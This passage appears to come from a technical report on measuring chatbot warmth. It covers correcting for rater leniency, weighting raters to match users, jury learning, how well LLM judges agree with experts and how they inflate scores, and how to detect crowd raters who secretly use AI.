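The model estimates all four from the full set of scores, then calculates the warmth score each reply would get from a rater of average strictness. In a simpler case, rater A gives one chatbot an average of 5, and rater B gives another chatbot an average of 4. Both also score the same 20 extra replies, which average 5 from A and 3 from B. B is evidently two points stricter, so the second chatbot would have got about a 6 from A, which makes it the warmer of the two despite its lower raw score.

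The correction depends on those 20 shared replies. If A and B had rated no replies in common, the developer couldn't tell whether low scores came from a strict rater or a cold chatbot. Assigning replies to raters at random can replace shared replies, but only if each rater scores enough replies to give a stable average. The crowd raters in Chi and colleagues' study each read one post and three replies, far too few to estimate one person's leniency.

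A good design can make it unnecessary to correct for raters' leniency. Kiuchi and colleagues had experts score all three versions of the counsellor with each simulated client they rated. Each expert's leniency therefore cancelled out in comparisons between versions, even though some experts rated more clients than others.

Neither approach helps when a rater uses little of the scale. Psychiatrist C's boundaries scores were nearly identical, so subtracting C's strictness would leave almost no information about which replies were better. The Rasch model also assumes that raters would rank the replies in the same order, apart from random error. If one rater rewards loyalty and another penalises it, the model counts their disagreement as random error. Its output includes measures of how well each rater's scores fit, and a poor fit is a reason to talk to the rater before discarding the data.

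### Making raters represent the users

Raters may be perfectly consistent and still differ from the people who will use the chatbot. Survey researchers handle this by giving more weight to groups that are under-represented in a sample. In the earlier example, the siding reply won 58% of choices because 60% of raters liked loyalty. Each group chose its preferred reply nine times in ten, so if only 40% of the chatbot's users like loyalty, the weighted share is

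0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.42

so the other reply wins. This costs some precision, because the project now relies more heavily on fewer people. A hundred raters weighted in this way are worth about 86 unweighted ones.

In 2025, Eckman and colleagues proposed copying the labels of under-represented raters in training data until each group's share of the labels matches its share of the population. They tested this in a simulation with two invented types of rater. Models trained on an unbalanced mixture gave badly calibrated probabilities, and copying labels reduced the problem.

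Researchers know each rater's type in a simulation, but in a real project they usually know only age, sex and education. Weighting by age corrects for differences in how people feel about loyalty only if age predicts those differences. In their political labelling study, Nakamura and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds predicted little once they accounted for the tasks. It would make more sense to ask raters and a sample of users a few direct questions, such as whether a good friend should take your side in a quarrel, and weight the ratings by their answers.

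### Keeping the disagreement

A project can also keep each rater's judgement, rather than weighting them all into a single number, and train a model to predict how different people would respond. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model learns to predict individual raters' labels. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system combines its members' predicted labels. This makes explicit whose opinions count, whereas in a majority vote that depends on who signed up to rate. Some later reward models predict a spread of scores for each reply instead of a single score, so a developer can at least see when people are divided.

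Both need more data than an average does. A model can't learn much about a rater from three replies, so it has to estimate that rater's judgements from those of raters who seem similar. It may also learn a careless rater's mistakes as if they were opinions. Asking raters to review some of their own labels later, as in the language-inference data that Chew and colleagues reanalysed, would help to separate mistakes from opinions.

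Predicting the disagreement doesn't settle what the chatbot should say. Suppose the two groups score the replies to Mara as follows:

| | Raters who like loyalty (60%) | Raters who dislike it (40%) | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that sides with Mara | 7 | 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Reply that only accepts her feelings | 5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5 |

A developer who maximises the average rating would choose the reply that takes sides, while one who protects the less satisfied group would choose the other reply, which nobody loves or strongly dislikes. Protecting the less satisfied group suits a reply to a stranger in distress, but it gives small groups a veto and can make a chatbot bland if the developer applies it everywhere.

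A third option is to learn which group Mara belongs to and give her what she likes. This seems right for tone and length, since she is the one reading. It is a poor way to decide whether to tell her that her sister is selfish, because Mara's taste for loyalty is no evidence about her sister. Separate questions about behaviour help here because the developer can let users' preferences settle how gentle or brief a reply is and write a rule for claims about people who aren't there. Some raters will dislike the rule, but they can at least read it and argue with it.

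### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can score thousands of replies for much less than a panel of experts would charge, and it can agree with experts surprisingly well. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, the same 21 questions as their experts, with some worked examples. Its median kappa with the experts' median score was 0.60, against 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 for the crowd. It also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where they agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67, against 0.17 for the crowd).

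Chi and colleagues found similar agreement with two newer judges:

| Weighted kappa | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The two judges with each other | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The two experts with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

On endorsement, both judges agreed with the experts' average much better than the experts agreed with each other. This doesn't mean the judges understood endorsement better, because an average contains less random error than one expert's score. If independent random error were the only reason the experts' kappa was 0.40 rather than 1, a third expert with as much error would be expected to reach a kappa of about 0.47 with their average, and a judge with no error about 0.73.

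The judges' 0.63 and 0.65 are still higher than the 0.47 expected of a third expert, but the difference is uncertain because there were only 60 replies. The confidence interval for the experts' agreement with each other reached 0.64. If the true value were 0.60, a third expert would be expected to reach 0.67, slightly more than either judge. A fairer comparison, which needs at least three experts, leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge or that expert agrees better with the rest.

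Chi and colleagues also used Qwen's own endorsement scores to choose replies that varied widely in endorsement. This raises kappa, so agreement on ordinary replies would probably be lower. The judges' close agreement with each other is also weak evidence that their ratings are right because, as the researchers acknowledge, language models may share blind spots.

Agreement can be poor on the question that matters most even when the median is high. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, but its kappa was only 0.17 on whether a supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, where the experts reached 0.49 with each other. A developer who wanted to flag dismissive replies automatically could not have told from the median that Gemini was poorly suited to the task.

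### Inflated scores

LLM judges also tend to give higher scores than human experts. For MentalAlign-70k, a set of ratings of replies to mental health messages, Badawi and colleagues compared four judges from 2024 and 2025 with three experts who had psychiatric training. On a five-point scale, the judges scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts. The judges ranked the nine models they assessed in much the same order as the experts (consistency ICCs of 0.84 to 0.91), but absolute agreement was poor (0.29 to 0.50).

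Those ICCs describe nine averages, each taken over 1,000 conversations, so they are weak evidence about single replies. The published errors are more informative about those. Even with each judge's average inflation subtracted, its empathy score for a single reply typically differed from the experts' by almost 0.9 points. Some of that difference is the experts' own error. They spent five to ten minutes on each conversation and gave seven scores to each of its ten replies, which works out to four to nine seconds per score, including reading time. These judges could probably tell a warm model from a cold one, but the data don't justify trusting them to identify a single cold reply.

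Kiuchi and colleagues show that the inflation isn't constant, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. They had four judges from 2026 score the counselling sessions that their 15 experts had rated. The table compares sessions where the counselling model had a minimal prompt with sessions where it had a structured one.

| | Overall, minimal prompt | Overall, structured prompt | Empathy, minimal prompt | Empathy, structured prompt |
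|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.19 | 3.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 2.75 | 3.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.72 | 3.56 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 2.64 | 3.89 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions. On overall quality, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 rated the minimal sessions higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two kinds almost equally. On empathy, all four judges ranked the two kinds correctly. There were only six sessions of each kind, but the result is a good reason to ask an LLM judge about named qualities and distrust its rating of overall quality. In their explanations, the judges often praised a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick progress towards a plan, while experts criticised the same sessions for being directive and reflecting emotions only superficially.

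Repeating the scoring wouldn't have exposed the problem, because GPT-5.5 gave the structured sessions an empathy score of 4 all 18 times. Those scores are perfectly repeatable but don't distinguish one session from another. Before using a judge, a developer needs experts' scores for a sample of the replies the judge will assess, including enough bad ones to show whether the judge detects them. The developer has to repeat this check whenever the judge, the prompt or the chatbot changes.

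### Raters who secretly use AI

All these methods assume that people make the ratings themselves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Some of these contractors rate qualities close to warmth. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. One of their guides specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

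One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. The reporting establishes that some contractors use AI, but a few anonymous interviews can't show how common this is.

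Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey. By contrast, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study in which Prolific, a recruitment platform, concluded that chatbots are not yet infiltrating online surveys. The study's participants had high approval ratings, so they may have been more careful than most. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could get into surveys, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and that outsiders can't test its detection tool.

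To catch work done by chatbots, reviewers at OpenAI's contractors look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable and require them to judge the overall pattern instead of one clue. Most of these signs are in written text, so if a rater asks a chatbot which of two replies is warmer and then clicks a button, reviewers have only the timing to check. Requiring a short written reason gives reviewers more to examine, but it also gives raters more work that they may want to hand to a chatbot.

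Raters' secret use of AI is a particular problem because it can raise agreement. Two raters who consult the same chatbot will often give the same score, and both scores will reflect the chatbot's tendency to rate generously. A developer who then checks an LLM judge against those ratings is partly comparing language models with each other.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of them with suggestions that were openly from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but people felt more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Testing the model against those labels raised its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some labels. This happened even though people could reject any suggestion, so a project shouldn't count human approval of an LLM judge's scores as an independent check.

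*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a statistical test that doesn't need any written text. It checks whether a rater's labels help predict other raters' labels after accounting for the labels a language model would have given. An honest rater's labels should improve the prediction more than labels copied from a model, which should add very little. When the quality being rated is warmth, though, an honest rater with unusual taste might also add little, so a low result is a better reason to look more closely at the rater's work than to dismiss it.

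Some raters are unreliable without using AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst. Questions with known answers would catch this person fairly quickly. They could also catch some AI users if they included replies that chatbots tend to misjudge, such as polite ones that dismiss the user's feelings. The project would first have to check that honest raters usually get those questions right.
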